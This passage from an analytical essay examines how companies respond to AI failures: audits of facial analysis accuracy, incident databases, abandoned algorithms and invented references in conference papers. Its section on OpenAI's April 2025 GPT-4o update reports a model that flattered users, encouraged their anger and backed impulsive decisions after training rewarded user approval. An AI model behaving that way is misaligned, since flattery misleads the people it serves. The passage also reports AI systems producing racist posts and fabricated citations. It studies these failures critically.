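| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon, which auditors had already named, had their smallest performance gaps between demographic groups on gender, the task they had been publicly criticized for. Their largest gaps were on age, where both products did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks the public hears about.

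Amazon's timing supports this. Its software got the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong in August 2018, before any of these auditors had named the company. By October 2019, nine months after *Actionable Auditing* appeared, it was 99.75% accurate on the celebrity photos. The tests used different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved after appearing in the first audit, and Amazon seems to have improved after appearing in the second. General progress in the industry doesn't explain that sequence well.

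The pattern across tasks has other possible explanations. Microsoft's software got only one of 1,600 pictures wrong, and accuracy that high (99.94%) leaves almost no room for a gap. Amazon's made four errors, and even if all four had involved the same group, the gap would have been only one percentage point. Guessing age is much harder, with an overall accuracy of 74% for Microsoft and 58% for Amazon, so large gaps were possible. Raji and colleagues also estimated each celebrity's age from the picture's upload date. Some pictures were probably taken earlier, which would make correct guesses look wrong and could affect some groups more than others.

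I think much of the gap in gender accuracy between Clarifai and the other companies most likely exists because the others responded to the audits. Clarifai managed only 86% on the same pictures, so they weren't trivially easy. Its product wasn't generally weak, because it matched Amazon's at finding faces and was better at naming celebrities. The age results are weaker evidence that the companies neglected everything else, since nobody knows how large those gaps were before the audits.

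A repair can also cause new harm. In 2019, Google wanted more scans of dark-skinned faces to improve face recognition on its phones. Its contractors targeted homeless people and students, according to The New York Times. IBM built a diverse set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to that use. Raji and colleagues also question the task of guessing gender, because software that does so excludes nonbinary people even when it works as designed. Equal accuracy may therefore be the wrong goal.

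### OpenAI's explanation of a flattering model

Unlike Google's patch and the facial analysis updates, OpenAI's response to a 2025 failure came with a detailed public account of what had gone wrong. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot had become excessively flattering. It also encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, then began restoring the previous version of the model on April 28.

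A week after the release, OpenAI published its diagnosis in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During training, a model receives a reward for each answer, based on several signals. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

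According to the post, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release.

This is a better account of a root cause than companies usually give, because it names a change to the training objective and explains how that change could have produced the failure. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the new signal, and outsiders couldn't run one. Restoring the old model undid every change in the update at once, so it didn't show which change was responsible. The old model had also flattered users to some extent, and restoring it didn't fix that.

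OpenAI had an easier choice than Google because it already had a better version of its product. Google had no earlier version of Photos without the fault, so it had to block the label, withdraw the app or leave people exposed to the fault while it worked on a fix.

### What incident databases record

Well-known cases like these may be unusual. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, mostly from the news. Since 2023, the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained a response from the company or person responsible. They had tagged 163 reports (3.4%), covering 48 incidents.

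Richards and colleagues counted only five of the tagged reports as official responses volunteered by the system's developer or user. Most were something else, such as a victim calling for new laws or a spokesperson answering a journalist's question. One of the five was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had started posting racist messages within a day of its release. In another, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. OpenAI's post about GPT-4o would have been an exception, but it came out a few weeks after the researchers downloaded the data.

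Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a much broader definition and found many more responses. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each, and had a language model extract any action taken in response to the incident. It found at least one action in 6,902 articles, or 71%. These included lawsuits, fines, and promises that may not have been kept. The model then sorted the actions into 32 types, with up to five types per article.

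Investigations were the most common type in all three databases, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified articles. Courts, police or regulators took action in 34% to 45%, and someone restricted or switched off a system in 20% to 25%. An investigation could be a search for a root cause, but the label doesn't show who investigated, whether they found anything, or whether the finding led to a repair. The language model also classified the articles using the names of the types without definitions, so it could have counted a police inquiry as an investigation.

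Technical repairs seem to be a small part of what the articles describe. Popchanovska and colleagues group the 32 types into eight categories, one of which covers changes to a model, its security or its content filters. They report shares for six of the other categories, which leaves about 15% of all labels in each database for technical measures and company governance combined. The technical share must therefore be smaller than that, and it includes filters, which are patches. However, a few of the restrictions counted in other categories also involved technical work.

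The true share is almost certainly higher. Popchanovska and colleagues stress that retraining a model, unlike a lawsuit, usually leaves no public record. For example, Google's Nest camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google rushed to fix it before customers could use it, a person familiar with the incident told The New York Times. People outside Google know about the failure and the repair only because that person spoke up. The databases also overlap, and each entry relies on a single article, often the first one, which may have appeared before the company had time to act.

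Popchanovska and colleagues traced three cases of invented legal citations, including Mata's lawsuit, and found penalties for lawyers in all of them but no reported change to the software. They did find a technical change in another case, in which ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. ChatGPT now searches current news when it looks for information about people. This should prevent some false stories for the same reasons that retrieval helps with legal research, and it has the same limits.

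### When organizations give up on an algorithm

Some organizations stop using a faulty system instead of repairing it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, 16 of them outside the United States. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. The researchers chose well-documented cases from many fields, so this figure isn't a success rate for campaigns in general.

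Most organizations that gave up a system chose to, and relatively few published their reasons. Publicity sometimes seems to have been decisive. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years testing a tool that predicted child abuse when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. The department decided to stop two weeks later, after a senator had asked about racial bias. Many organizations also cited Gender Shades when they suspended their sale or use of facial recognition, a much bigger change than making a gender classifier more accurate.

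Courts took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm cut some people's home care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

Abandoning a system can remove a root cause if the cause was the decision to use a prediction at all. It also ends every other failure of that system there, including unnoticed ones. But people learn little if the organization doesn't say what was wrong, and another organization can then buy or build something similar.

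Johnson and colleagues also describe a repair that went deeper than most. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it made far more errors than advertised. According to Richards and colleagues, a spokesperson at first pointed out that hospitals could adjust the tool themselves. Epic later rebuilt it to use different inputs and predict a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Changing the target also reduced the bias in the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

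### Invented references in research papers

Researchers who study language models have had a publicized failure of their own. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for references to nonexistent work in 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They extracted about 740,000 references and compared the titles of those that appeared to be from the same conferences or from arXiv with large databases of papers. The similarity of two titles was

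1 − *d*/max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn title *s*₁ into title *s*₂, and |*s*₁| and |*s*₂| are their lengths. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, the researchers searched for the work by hand.

They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and it reached 3.7% at EMNLP in November 2025, the last conference they checked. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers checked only some references and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

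Mata's lawyers had made the same mistake in 2023, and the authors and reviewers at these conferences were probably among the people who knew most about it. At EMNLP, papers on the safety and alignment of language models were among those with higher rates of nonexistent references. Knowing why models invent references evidently doesn't make people check them. Sakai and colleagues caution, however, that some authors may not have used a language model for their references. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, listed at least one nonexistent paper that more than one author cited.

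Sakai and colleagues recommend automatic checks before submission and corrections afterward, and they oppose immediate penalties. Their own software would help. Of the 77 papers in which it found four or more unmatched references, 59 contained at least one invented reference. But about two-thirds of the papers with invented references had only one or two unmatched references, and most papers with so few had no invented ones, so people would still have to check many papers by hand.

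The organizers of NeurIPS, a larger AI conference, also avoided harsh measures at first. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported invented references in about 1% of the papers it checked from the previous conference. The organizers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper and that they had already told reviewers to look for such errors.

Automatic checks are a patch, and probably a good one, because a reference either exists or doesn't. They would not catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain, the kind of error that remained in legal research tools after companies added retrieval. They could also miss an invented paper if it is listed in a database.

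### Judging research from products

A change in a product is weak evidence of how much research went into it. Google could have spent years studying why its software confused people with animals while Photos users saw the same empty search results. A company can also make a large improvement with little new research, for example by buying more photographs. Companies' publications don't supply the missing evidence, since they contain little about the patches that companies use.

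A company's products are better evidence of how widely a repair works than of the research behind it. If the errors on one task disappear and similar errors on another remain, the company probably didn't remove a cause that the two tasks share. It may still have understood that cause and decided that fixing the second task wasn't worth the expense.

Auditors could learn more by choosing at random what to publicize. They would test several companies on several tasks, publish the results for some companies on one task each, and test everything again a year later. If only the publicized tasks improved, the companies had responded with narrow repairs. If the named companies improved on every task and the others did not, the publicity had probably led to more general improvements. But the auditors would have to stay silent for a year about harmful errors in products that people were using, and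 many would understandably refuse.
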